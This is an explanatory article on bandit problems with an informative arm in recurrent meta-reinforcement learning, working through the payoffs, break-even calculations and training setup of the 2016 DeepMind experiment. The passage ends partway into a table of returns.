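# Bandit experiments with an informative arm in recurrent meta-reinforcement learning

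## Background: bandits, networks that learn within a task, and the two papers of 2016

Bandit experiments with an informative arm test whether an agent will accept a smaller reward now to learn something that raises its later rewards. They are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network on a long series of problems with eleven options each. One option paid less on average than any of the others, but its payout showed which of the others was best. The trained network chose this informative option first.

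### Bandits and regret

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options called arms. Each choice, called a pull, returns a reward drawn from the chosen arm's own probability distribution, which the agent does not know at the start. An episode is a fixed number of pulls on one bandit, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can during the episode.

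The usual score is regret, the expected reward an agent loses by comparison with always pulling the best arm. If the best arm pays $\mu^*$ on average and the arm pulled at step $t$ pays $\mu_{a_t}$, the regret over $T$ pulls is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

An agent that knew the best arm from the start would have zero regret. Any other agent has to divide its pulls between exploiting (pulling the arm that looks best so far) and exploring (pulling some other arm to find out more).

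Suppose an agent has five pulls on a bandit with two arms. Arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B also pays a fixed amount, but the agent does not know whether it is 1 (probability 0.4) or 0 (probability 0.6). An agent that sticks to A collects 2.5. An agent that tries B first expects 0.4 from that pull, 0.1 less than A pays. It then knows which arm is better, so each of its four remaining pulls is worth 0.7 on average instead of 0.5. This gain in later expected reward, 0.8 in total, is the value of information. The exploring agent therefore has an expected total of 3.2 (2.5 − 0.1 + 0.8) and an expected regret of 0.3, against 1.0 for the agent that never tries B. With a single pull, there would be no later reward to improve, so A would be the right choice.

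### Trying a promising arm and buying information

In this example, the agent needs to learn about arm B, which might also be the best arm. Two of the most widely used bandit strategies depend on an arm having both properties, because they explore by testing arms that have some chance of being best. Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the agent's current beliefs and pulls the arm that would be best in that world, so it would try B first with probability 0.4. The upper confidence bound strategy (UCB) pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, so it would try B at once because B's reward could be 1.

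Sometimes the most useful arm to pull has no chance of being the best one. Russo and Van Roy (2014) illustrate this with a small problem in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. In a version with ten candidate arms, one candidate gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give nothing. An eleventh arm gives a reward of $1/(2k)$, where $k$ is the position of the rewarding candidate, which is 0.5 for the first position, 0.25 for the second, and down to 0.05 for the tenth. The agent knows in advance that the eleventh arm is not the best, because its reward is always below 1, but pulling it once identifies the rewarding candidate.

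Thompson sampling never pulls the eleventh, revealing arm, because that arm cannot be the best. UCB, if it starts with the same knowledge, never pulls it either, because some candidate always has a higher optimistic estimate. Both try the candidates one at a time and waste 4.5 pulls on average before they find the best one, a loss that grows in proportion to the number of candidates. An agent that pulls the revealing arm first loses less than 1 in total, however many candidates there are. Many versions of UCB start without prior knowledge and pull every arm once, including the revealing arm, but they cannot use its payout to choose among the others. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) repeats the example and explains that Thompson sampling suits problems in which testing the most promising actions is also the best way to learn which one is optimal.

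The eleventh arm provides what Russo and Van Roy call "indirect information", which is feedback about actions other than the one taken. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived and add a more practical one, in which a shop recommends several products at a time to a customer of unknown type. If the shop knew the type, it would show only products of that type, so Thompson sampling and UCB always offer assortments of a single type and learn about one type per round. A mixed assortment is never ideal, but it tests several types at once.

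Neither problem, however, requires the agent to give up immediate reward for information. A blind guess among the ten candidates earns 0.1 on average, while the revealing arm earns about 0.15, so an agent that maximized only its next expected reward would also pull the revealing arm. In the limiting case that Russo and Van Roy work out for the shop, the mixed assortment likewise has the highest expected reward in the next round. An arm that is certain not to be the best can therefore still have the highest expected reward on the first pull. Wang and colleagues, who cite Russo and Van Roy's work as a precedent, chose rewards that do require the agent to give up immediate reward. The first pull of their informative arm earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a guess among the candidates.

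An earlier experiment in the same paper is a milder case. The winning chances of its two arms always add up to one, so pulling either arm gives information about both. An agent can use that link while always pulling the arm it currently rates highest, so it never has to choose between reward and information.

The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected total reward for the distribution the bandits are drawn from. It pulls an informative arm whenever the information is worth more than the immediate reward given up to get it. But Russo and Van Roy note that computing this policy, or even storing it, is infeasible for most problems. The two papers of 2016 instead trained a network on many bandits from one distribution so that it would learn a good policy.

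### How a network learns while its weights stay fixed

A recurrent neural network has a memory, a list of internal activations called the hidden state, which it carries from one step to the next. In the bandit experiments of Wang and colleagues the network receives three inputs before each pull: the arm it pulled last, the reward that followed, and the number of the current step. Leaving out the step number, the update is

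$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are the last arm and reward, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A final layer turns $h_t$ into a probability for each arm.

At the start of an episode the hidden state is blank, so the first pull can reflect only what the weights encode about this kind of bandit. The reward from that pull then enters the network and changes the hidden state, which changes the probabilities for the second pull, and so on. By the fifth pull the hidden state can hold a summary of the episode so far, though the weights have not changed. When the next episode begins, the experimenter clears the hidden state, and the network starts again on a new bandit.

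Over thousands of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the network's total reward per episode, averaged over the distribution of bandits. Researchers call this slow process the outer loop and the fast learning within an episode the inner loop. Together, the two loops make up meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of a neighbouring field, explains that ordinary algorithms learn policies, while meta-RL methods learn all or part of the learning algorithm.

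Two checks support the claim that learning happens in the inner loop. Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero before testing, so any improvement within an episode had to come from the hidden state. They also trained networks without the reward input, and those networks performed at chance on every bandit task.

How the outer loop measures success strongly affects whether an agent learns to use an informative arm. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes methods that give the agent a free period of exploration, in which rewards do not count, from methods that count every reward from the first step. The 2016 method is of the second kind. A low payout on the first pull lowers the score for the episode, so the pull is worth making only if later pulls make up the loss. In a free period, the low payout would not affect the score. If the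 outer loop scored each pull only by its own reward, it would train the agent to avoid the informative arm.

Beck and colleagues describe the method as a trade-off. The trained agent adapts to a new task from very little experience, but training it takes far more data than ordinary learning would, and it may fail on tasks from outside the training distribution. For example, a network that has learned to use an informative arm in one family of bandits may not be able to use one in a different family.

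### From 2001 to November 2016

Both the extra input and the fixed weights predate their use in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trace their approach to 2001 work by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues, in which a recurrent network learned to fit a new mathematical function from a few examples. At each step the network received the next input to the function and the correct output for the previous one.

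In a companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) say that the weights act as the learning algorithm, while signals circulating in the network store what it has learned about the current function. In their simplest test, the network received sequences of 256 examples, each sequence generated by one of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs. After training, it needed about ten examples to learn a new function. Of the recurrent designs they tried, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose gated memory cells can hold a value over many steps, succeeded fully. Wang and colleagues later used an LSTM too. Younger and colleagues found that the memory cells held a different four-digit binary code for each of the sixteen functions. An agent that has just pulled an informative arm similarly needs to store a label for one arm out of ten.

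These early networks had an easier job in one respect, because they received the correct answer at every step, whatever they did. A bandit returns only the reward of the arm that the agent pulled, so the agent's choices determine what it can learn from, and the network has to learn how to explore as well as how to use what it finds. Duan (2017), in *Meta Learning for Control*, a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, also remarks that the recurrent learners of that period were tested only on low-dimensional synthetic data.

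Two groups applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning almost simultaneously. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), from the University of California, Berkeley and OpenAI, is dated 9 November 2016 on its publication page. Its title, read "RL squared", refers to a fast reinforcement learning algorithm produced by a slow one. The DeepMind paper, with Jane Wang as lead author and Matthew Botvinick as last author, followed later that month. It acknowledges the Berkeley work as closely related research that appeared while its own was nearing completion. A one-page abstract, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2017), later appeared in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society. It mentions five experiments without describing them, so the details of the informative-arm task have to come from DeepMind's 2016 paper.

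The two methods share a principle but differ in their components. Beck and colleagues treat them as one method, which they call RL², and cite both papers for it. Grouping the methods is reasonable, but it makes it easy to credit both papers with both sets of results. Only Wang and colleagues used an informative arm. In the bandits of Duan and colleagues, each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Pulling one arm therefore gives no information about the others, and any arm could be the best at the outset. An agent can learn to explore well on such bandits without ever encountering an arm that is worth pulling only for the information it gives.

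Wang and colleagues wrote that the Berkeley group had focused primarily on "relatively unstructured task distributions", while they themselves were interested in tasks with a regular structure that a network could learn to exploit. They called the two perspectives complementary.

### "Trial" and "episode"

The two papers use "trial" and "episode" in opposite senses. Wang and colleagues call a single choice of an arm a trial and the whole series of choices on one bandit an episode. Duan and colleagues call the whole series a trial, and in their bandit experiments each episode is a single choice. From here on, "pull" means a single choice and "episode" means the whole series, whichever paper is under discussion.

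| Term used here | Meaning | Wang and colleagues | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | One choice of an arm | Trial | Episode |
| Episode | All pulls on one bandit, after which the memory is cleared | Episode | Trial |

Later work added other names for the longer unit. Beck and colleagues call it a "trial" or "lifetime", and *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) calls it a "meta-episode".

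The two papers use "episode" differently, which can badly distort a comparison. The 500 episodes in one of Duan and colleagues' bandit settings are 500 pulls on one bandit, while the 20,000 training episodes in Wang and colleagues' first bandit experiment are 20,000 different bandits with 100 pulls on each, or two million pulls in all.

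## Designing the task: payoffs that make information worth its cost

The payoffs of a bandit determine how much reward an agent gives up now to get information and how much that information adds to later rewards. In the task that Wang and colleagues built, the immediate loss is small and the later gain is large. Both are easy to calculate exactly because the payouts have no noise and the agent has only one thing to find out.

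### The eleven arms

Ten of the eleven arms are candidates. At the start of each episode, the program randomly picks one of them as the target, which pays 5 on every pull. The other nine candidates pay 1. The eleventh arm is the informative one, and it has the same position in every episode. It pays one tenth of the target's number, from 0.1 if the target is arm 1 to 1.0 if it is arm 10. An episode lasts five pulls.

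Each candidate has one chance in ten of being the target, so the first pull of any candidate gives an average reward of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The informative arm gives an average of 0.55 across its ten possible rewards, so choosing it first gives up an average of 0.85 on that pull. Its highest reward, 1.0, equals that of an ordinary candidate, and the agent can interpret this reward correctly only because it knows which arm it pulled.

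The table compares four ways of playing. Its totals are calculations from the payoffs, not results from a trained agent.

| Pulls in the episode | Informative arm first, then the target | Search until the target turns up | A new candidate on every pull | Target known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 10.55 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 15 |
| 4 | 15.55 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 20 |
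| 5 | 20.55 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 25 |

A searching agent tries the candidates one at a time and stays with the target once it finds it. It has found the target by pull $t$ with probability $t/10$, so pull $t$ earns $1 + 0.4t$ on average. Over five pulls, this gives 1.4 + 1.8 + 2.2 + 2.6 + 3.0 = 11.0. In half of all episodes, the agent never finds the target. An agent that tries a new candidate every time, even after finding the target, earns an average of 1.4 per pull and 7.0 in total.

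Over five pulls, choosing the informative arm first gives a regret of 4.45, compared with 14 for the search and 18 for constant switching. Trying one candidate before the informative arm is also worse than starting with the informative arm. It earns about 17.4, because in nine episodes out of ten the guess is wrong and only delays the information by one pull.

These are averages, and a single episode can be misleading. An agent that pulls the informative arm first always earns a total between 20.1 and 21.0, while one that searches for the target can earn anything from 5 to 25. In one episode out of five, the searching agent finds the target on its first or second pull and earns at least as much as an agent that pulled the informative arm first.

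### Break-even points

With one pull, the informative arm loses by 0.55 to 1.4. With two pulls it already wins by 5.55 to 3.2. A general formula shows how this depends on the design. Suppose there are $N$ candidates, the target pays $D$ more than the others, and the episode has $T$ pulls, with $T$ no larger than $N$. Compared with searching, knowing the target after the first pull raises the later reward by

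$$V = D\,(T-1)\left(1 - \frac{T+2}{2N}\right).$$

In the 2016 task $D$ is 4 and $N$ is 10, so the information is worth 3.2 in an episode of two pulls and 10.4 in an episode of five. The agent gives up 0.85 to get it in both cases, so over five pulls it gains about twelve times what it gives up. The task shows whether an agent can find and use information when the gain is much larger than the loss, but it reveals little about how the agent would act if the two were close.

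Discounting can reverse the choice. A discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for every pull the agent has to wait for it. With two pulls, using the informative arm first is worth $0.55 + 5\gamma$ and searching is worth $1.4 + 1.8\gamma$, so searching is better when $\gamma$ is below $0.85/3.2$, or about 0.27. With five pulls, this threshold falls to about 0.22. Wang and colleagues trained with a factor of 0.8. At that factor, five pulls are worth 12.4 with the informative arm first and 6.8 with searching, so discounting gave their agent no reason to avoid the informative arm.

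An uncertain ending works like a discount on future rewards. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* describes a gambler who plays a slot machine until friends arrive at an unknown time. If the gambler expects fewer plays than the machine has arms, he should settle for the best arm found early rather than keep trying new ones. An informative arm changes this advice because one pull replaces the whole search. If each pull of the 2016 task were followed by another with a fixed probability, using the informative arm would be better than searching once episodes averaged more than about 1.3 pulls.

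### Why Thompson sampling and UCB pass over the informative arm

For an agent that knows the rules of the 2016 task, there are ten possible worlds, one for each position of the target. The informative arm is not the best arm in any of them, so Thompson sampling never pulls it, however many pulls remain. Instead, it tries a random candidate and, if that pays 1, rules it out and tries another. This is the search strategy in the table, which has an expected total of 11.0. When Wang and colleagues gave Thompson sampling the true prior, it likewise searched the candidates and exploited the target if it found it.

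The algorithm updates its beliefs correctly, but nothing leads it to pull the informative arm first. If it were forced to, it would rule out nine of the ten worlds and then pull the target arm four times, for an expected total of 20.55.

UCB has a different difficulty. In its standard form it adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far, and the tutorial gives the bonus as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.5 \log t}{n}},$$

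where $t$ is the number of the current pull and $n$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm. An untried arm has no finite upper bound, so UCB pulls every arm once before it repeats any. With eleven arms and five pulls, it never finishes this first round. Wang and colleagues report that UCB did worse than Thompson sampling because it went on sampling new arms even when it had found the target early. If all five pulls go to candidates, it earns 7.0. If it takes the eleven arms in random order, the informative arm is sometimes among the five and the average falls to about 6.6, since UCB cannot use its payout to find the target.

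Giving UCB knowledge of the links between arms would not solve the problem. *A Unified Approach to Translate Classical Bandit Algorithms to the Structured Bandit* (2018) studies bandits in which one hidden parameter determines the average reward of every arm, and adapts UCB to leave out arms that cannot be the best. In one of its examples, the third arm has an average reward of 1 if the parameter is below 3, and 4 otherwise. A few pulls of this arm would narrow down the parameter, but the adapted algorithm never pulls it because it is never the best arm. The paper proposes adding extra pulls of the most informative arm, with a probability that declines over time. This may be enough in a long run, but in an episode of five pulls, a random extra pull may come too late to be useful.

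### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy designed a rule that counts information about other arms as a benefit. Information-directed sampling compares the expected regret of the next pull with the amount that the pull would reveal about which arm is best. It measures this amount as a reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Ten equally likely targets have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, and a known target has an entropy of zero. For each way $\pi$ of dividing the next pull's probability among the arms, the rule calculates the information ratio

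$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ is the expected regret of the pull and $g(\pi)$ is the expected reduction in entropy. It then uses the division with the smallest ratio. Russo and Van Roy prove that it never needs to randomize between more than two arms. Randomizing is sometimes necessary, but in the two examples below a single arm has the smallest ratio.

The first is their own revealing-action example, in which pulling an extra arm that is never the best identifies the one candidate that gives a reward of 1 instead of 0. With ten candidates, a first guess has an expected regret of 0.9. It has a one in ten chance of being right and removing all 3.32 bits of uncertainty, but a wrong guess removes only 0.15 bits because nine possibilities remain. The average gain is 0.47 bits. The revealing arm has an expected regret of 0.85 and always removes all 3.32 bits.

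| First pull | Expected regret | Expected information (bits) | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing-action example, a candidate | 0.90 | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| Revealing-action example, the revealing arm | 0.85 | 3.32 | 0.22 |
| 2016 task, a candidate | 3.60 | 0.47 | 27.6 |
| 2016 task, the informative arm | 4.45 | 3.32 | 5.96 |

The revealing arm has the lower ratio, and its advantage grows with the number of candidates. With a hundred candidates, the ratio is about 12.1 for a guess and 0.14 for the revealing arm. In this example, regret and information conflict only when there are two or three candidates, because a guess then earns more on average than the revealing arm.

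In the 2016 task, immediate reward and information conflict from the first pull. The informative arm has a higher expected regret than a candidate, 4.45 against 3.60, but provides about seven times as much information. Its information ratio is 5.96, against 27.6 for a candidate, and no mixture of the two has a lower ratio, so information-directed sampling pulls the informative arm. This identifies the target, which the rule then pulls for the rest of the episode, collecting 20.55 in total on average. The ratios depend on the size of the rewards, so they are comparable only within one task.

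The rule gives the right answer without taking into account how many pulls remain. Russo and Van Roy designed it for long runs, in which one pull more or less hardly matters. In an episode with a single pull, it would still choose the informative arm and lose 0.85 on average. It is therefore a poor standard for judging whether an agent stops choosing the informative arm near the end of an episode.

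The knowledge gradient, an older rule that Russo and Van Roy discuss, does take the number of pulls into account. It scores an arm by adding its expected reward to the number of pulls left times the improvement that one observation would bring to the best available choice. On the first of five pulls, the best available choice is worth 1.4. The informative arm would raise this to 5, so its score is 0.55 + 4 × 3.6 = 14.95. A candidate would raise it only to 1.8, for a score of 3.0. In a one-pull episode, no later pulls can benefit from the information, so the rule picks a candidate. The rule therefore makes the right first choice for every episode length in the table. It succeeds by looking only one step ahead, which is all the 2016 task requires, because a single pull provides everything the agent needs to know.

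The knowledge gradient fails when one observation cannot change which arm looks best. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a known arm that wins half the time and an unknown arm that wins either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If the agent initially gives the better case a probability of at most one quarter, a single win cannot make the unknown arm look better than the known one. The rule therefore assigns no value to trying the unknown arm, even when thousands of pulls remain.

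A researcher comparing a trained network with information-directed sampling also needs to be careful about how to calculate the information gain. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, describe a common shortcut that replaces the information gain with a variance, which measures how much an arm's expected reward depends on which arm is best. In the 2016 task, this shortcut would make the rule wrongly choose a candidate over the informative arm. A candidate's reward is either 1 or 5, which gives a variance of 1.44, while the informative arm pays between 0.1 and 1.0, which gives a variance of 0.0825. The approximate ratio is then 9 for a candidate and 240 for the informative arm, and the rule prefers the lower ratio. The informative arm's payout identifies the target perfectly, but the variance reflects the size of the payouts rather than how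 much information they carry. With only ten possible worlds, the exact information gain is easy to calculate, so the shortcut is unnecessary.

Information also has to be relevant to the agent's choice. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) treats information as a means to reward. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a shop that may display as many products as it likes. Displaying everything is always best, because the customer then finds their favourite. But a shop that follows a rule rewarding any reduction in uncertainty may withhold the favourite to learn the customer's second choice. In the 2016 task the target's position is the only unknown, so an agent that valued information for its own sake would also pull the informative arm. To tell the two motives apart, a designer could add another low-paying arm whose payout reveals a random number unrelated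 to the target. An agent that seeks only useful information would ignore this arm.

### Choosing the cost and the number of pulls

The most direct way to make the decision closer is to lower the informative arm's payouts. With five pulls, pulling that arm first would beat searching until its average payout fell to −9. Another way is to make the target less valuable. If the target paid 1.2 instead of 5, pulling the informative arm first would earn 5.35 over five pulls and searching would earn 5.30.

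A safe arm has a known, fairly good payout and gives the agent no information. Adding one increases the reward the agent gives up by pulling the informative arm, without changing the other arms. Russo and Van Roy add such an arm to one of their problems and call it an outside option. If the 2016 task had a safe arm that always paid 4, the agent would give up 3.45 instead of 0.85 on its first pull of the informative arm. Over five pulls, starting with the informative arm would earn 20.55, and pulling only the safe arm would earn 20. Over four pulls, the safe arm would earn more, 16 compared with 15.55.

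This version would be a more demanding test than the original. An agent that weighs cost against benefit should start with the safe arm in a four-pull episode and the informative arm in a five-pull episode, whereas an agent that has only learned to start with the informative arm would do so in both. In the original task, the best first pull changes only between one-pull and two-pull episodes, and a one-pull episode ends before the agent can use the information.

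Longer episodes make the information more valuable only until a search is certain to have located the target. A searching agent knows where the target is after nine failures, so its average total loss cannot exceed 18, however long the episode. Five pulls for ten candidates is a useful length because a search fails half the time.

### Choosing the noise and the code

Without noise, one pull of the informative arm identifies the target, and a second is wasted. In the 2016 task, the informative arm's possible payouts are 0.1 apart. If the designer added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, an agent that matched each payout to the nearest possible value would identify the target about 71% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be right only about 44% of the time. The agent might then do better to pull the informative arm again, or to test the most likely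 candidate and try its neighbours if it paid 1. The number of informative pulls alone would no longer show whether the agent was playing well.

Alessio Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, varied the noise in a closely related task. Their bandit has five arms, the first of which is always a "magic action" whose average payout is the best arm's index divided by five. The other arms have average payouts between 1 and 5. The researchers raised the standard deviation of the magic arm's noise from 0 to 1 while lowering that of the other arms from 1 to 0, so the magic arm's clue to the best arm became less reliable as direct testing became more reliable.

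A transformer, a network that processes the whole history of pulls at once, was trained to identify the best arm with 90% confidence in as few pulls as possible. As the noise increased, the network used the magic arm for a smaller share of its pulls. At every noise level, the number of pulls it needed stayed close to a theoretical minimum. A version of information-directed sampling that used the trained network's estimates of which arm was best stopped using the magic arm earlier and needed more pulls.

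The network adjusted well to the quality of the clue, but this is not evidence that it would give up reward for information. Its training objective depended on the number of pulls and not on rewards, so it was not penalized for the magic arm's low reward. In a further test, Russo and colleagues measured regret. The network explored until it was confident, then kept pulling the arm it had identified, and had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling. But it was still exploring as it had learned to in training, where rewards did not count. To study the tradeoff between reward and information, a designer has to include rewards in training as well as in the final score.

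The designer also chooses how the informative arm's payout encodes the target. Wang and colleagues spaced the ten payouts evenly, 0.1 apart. In the revealing-action example, by contrast, the payouts for the ninth and tenth candidates are 0.056 and 0.050, a difference that even slight noise would hide. Wang and colleagues also gave their network each reward as a separate symbol instead of a number, which made the code easier to learn.

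The code has to stay the same across episodes because the agent learns it during training. If the designer drew a new random code for every episode, the informative arm's payouts would have the same range and average but carry no information. The best policy would then be to search the candidates, which would earn an average of 11.0. Comparing the two versions would show whether an agent pulls the arm for its information or for some other reason.

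A code can also reveal only part of the answer. Suppose the informative arm still paid 0.55 on average but revealed only whether the target was among the first five candidates or the last five. After pulling it, the agent would have five arms to search instead of ten. Over five pulls this would earn 12.55, more than the 11.0 from searching all ten. Over three pulls it would earn 4.95, less than the 5.4 from searching all ten. The break-even point would move from between one and two pulls to between three and four.

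Networks can learn to combine partial answers of this kind. Russo and colleagues trained their model on a task in which each pull reveals only whether the hidden arm lies above or below the one pulled. With 256 arms, the model always found the hidden arm in at most eight pulls, the number repeated halving requires.

### Linking several informative arms

If one informative arm reveals only the position of another, the agent has to plan further ahead. Russo and colleagues built such chains in a noiseless ten-armed bandit. The agent knows the position of the first magic arm, and each magic arm's payout gives the position of the next. The last one's payout identifies the best arm. With one or two magic arms, the trained network followed the chain from the beginning. In one episode with two magic arms, it pulled arm 0, which paid 0.4, then arm 4, which paid 0.9, and stopped after identifying arm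 9 as the best without pulling it.

With longer chains, the network tried arms at random until it hit a magic arm, then followed the chain from there. In an example with six magic arms, it first pulled an ordinary arm, then a magic arm partway along the chain, and identified the best arm after six pulls. This strategy took fewer pulls on average than starting at the beginning of a long chain. A designer who wants the agent to follow every step therefore has to make sure that joining the chain partway gives it no advantage.

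Each additional step also uses a pull. If the 2016 task required a chain of two informative arms, each paying 0.55 on average, following it would earn 16.1 over five pulls. A chain of three would earn 11.65, only slightly more than the 11.0 from searching, and a chain of four would earn 7.2.

The rules described above may lead an agent to skip a chain even when it is worth following. If the first payout reveals only where to find the next informative arm, it gives no information about the target by itself. The knowledge gradient and information-directed sampling both measure what one observation reveals, so the first step would have no benefit under either. To follow such a chain, an agent would have to value an observation for what it makes possible later.

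### Fixing or moving the informative arm

Wang and colleagues kept the informative arm in the same place, so a network could store the arm's position in its weights during training. This makes the task easier and leaves it unclear whether the network has learned anything more general than to start with arm 11. Moving the arm at random in each episode, without any other change, would remove the decision that the task is meant to test.

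If the agent does not know where the informative arm is, all eleven arms have the same expected reward on the first pull, about 1.32. The agent can only try arms until it happens to find the target or the informative arm. Even if it always recognized the informative arm from its reward, it would earn about 12.8 over five pulls, well below 20.55. The agent might use the information skilfully once it had it, but it would never have chosen to give up reward to get it.

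To keep that choice, the designer has to show the agent where the informative arm is in each episode, for example with an extra input that marks its position. The agent then knows from the start which arm gives less reward and reveals the target. The first pull again reduces reward by 0.85, but an agent that habitually pulls one particular arm no longer earns 20.55.

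## Training the network, and the result reported in 2016

The calculations so far assume an agent that knows which arm is informative, how its payouts encode the target and how much the target pays. Wang and colleagues gave their network none of these rules, so it had to learn them from its own rewards over a long series of episodes.

### One training episode

Each training episode follows the same steps:

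1. The program randomly picks one of the ten candidates as the target and resets the network's memory.
2. Before each pull, the network receives the last arm it pulled, the last reward and the number of the current step. On the first pull there is no last arm or reward to enter.
3. The LSTM combines these inputs with its memory. It then produces a score for each of the eleven arms and an estimate of the reward still to come.
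4. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws an arm according to them.
5. The chosen arm pays its reward, which becomes an input for the next pull.
6. After the fifth pull, the learning algorithm uses the five rewards to adjust the weights, and a new episode begins.

The softmax gives arm $a$, with score $z_a$, the probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

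An arm whose score is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn. During training the network always draws arms at random according to their scores, so it keeps trying lower-scoring arms as long as the scores are close.

The team later published an article in *Nature Neuroscience* on the same kind of network as a model of the brain's prefrontal cortex. In its methods section, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), the joint first authors, write out how the LSTM updates its memory:

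$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b), \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t).$$

$x_t$ stands for the inputs, $c_t$ for the contents of the memory cells and $h_t$ for the hidden state that the rest of the network reads. The symbol $\circ$ means that each cell has its own multiplier. The three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ take values between 0 and 1 and control how much each cell keeps, takes in and passes on. If $f_t$ is close to 1 and $i_t$ is close to 0, a cell carries its contents to the next pull almost unchanged.

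### The loss function

The learning algorithm is advantage actor-critic. The "actor" part of the network chooses arms, and the "critic" part estimates future reward. For the details, Wang and colleagues refer to two other DeepMind papers. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version of the algorithm that the experiment builds on. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes.

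For a five-pull episode, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{5} A_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \;+\; \beta_v \sum_{t=1}^{5} \bigl(R_t - V(h_t)\bigr)^2 \;-\; \beta_e \sum_{t=1}^{5} H\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\bigr),$$

where $R_t$ is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards from pull $t$ to the end of the episode:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{5-t} r_5.$$

The first sum is the policy term. It contains the advantage, $A_t = R_t - V(h_t)$, which is the return minus the critic's estimate. If the return is higher than the estimate, the update makes the network more likely to choose the same arm the next time it is in the same state, and if the return is lower, less likely. Mnih and colleagues explain that subtracting such an estimate makes individual updates much less noisy without changing their average direction.

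The second sum is the value term, which trains the critic to predict the return. The actor and critic share the LSTM and differ only in their output layers, so errors in the critic also change the memory that the actor uses. If the critic predicts 0 and the return is 12, the squared error is 144, and a small weight $\beta_v$ keeps it from outweighing the policy term. Mnih and colleagues use the squared error, while the gradient in Wang and Kurth-Nelson corresponds to half of it. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose one, and the choice changes the effect of a given $\beta_v$ by a factor of two.

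The third sum is the entropy term. The entropy of the arm probabilities, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, is zero when the network is certain to pull one arm and reaches its maximum of about 2.4 when all eleven are equally likely. The loss subtracts the entropy, so less predictable choices lower the loss. Mnih and colleagues found that this term discouraged their agents from settling too early on a fixed, inferior policy.

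### The settings

Wang and colleagues list the following settings for this experiment.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Network | One LSTM with 48 units |
| Inputs | Last arm, last reward, step number |
| Copies of the agent running in parallel | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.8 |
| Weight of the value term $\beta_v$ | 0.05 |
| Weight of the entropy term $\beta_e$ | Lowered from 1.0 to 0 during training |
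| Steps unrolled | 5 |

The network has only about 14,000 weights, assuming one input for each possible reward and one for the step number. "Steps unrolled" is the number of pulls through which the algorithm traces the effect of a weight. Five steps cover the whole episode, so an error on the last pull can still change how the network learns to handle the first payout.

Mnih and colleagues ran many copies of an agent in parallel because consecutive moments in a video game resemble each other, and training on them in sequence can be unstable. Wang and colleagues used a single copy. Using only one probably matters less for the bandit task, because the program draws each episode's target independently.

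Wang and colleagues otherwise followed Mirowski and colleagues closely. The maze agents used RMSProp, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. In some of the maze runs, Mirowski and colleagues also multiplied the rewards by 0.3 or 0.5 and then clipped them, reducing any value above 1 to 1. Clipping the bandit's rewards without first scaling them down would reduce the target's 5 to 1, the same as every other candidate, and the informative arm would never be worth pulling. With the scaling, the target would still give at least twice as much reward as the other candidates, and the informative arm would remain the best first choice. Wang and colleagues do not mention clipping in their paper, so it is safest to leave the rewards as they are.

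### How later rewards count towards the first pull

The algorithm calculates the returns backwards from the fifth pull to the first. The running total starts at zero, and at each pull the algorithm multiplies it by 0.8 and adds that pull's reward. The table shows this calculation for two episodes in which arm 2 is the target. The first is an invented example of what might happen early in training, when the network is still choosing at random. In the second, the network plays the best strategy.

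| Pull | Early episode: arm | Reward | Return | Best strategy: arm | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
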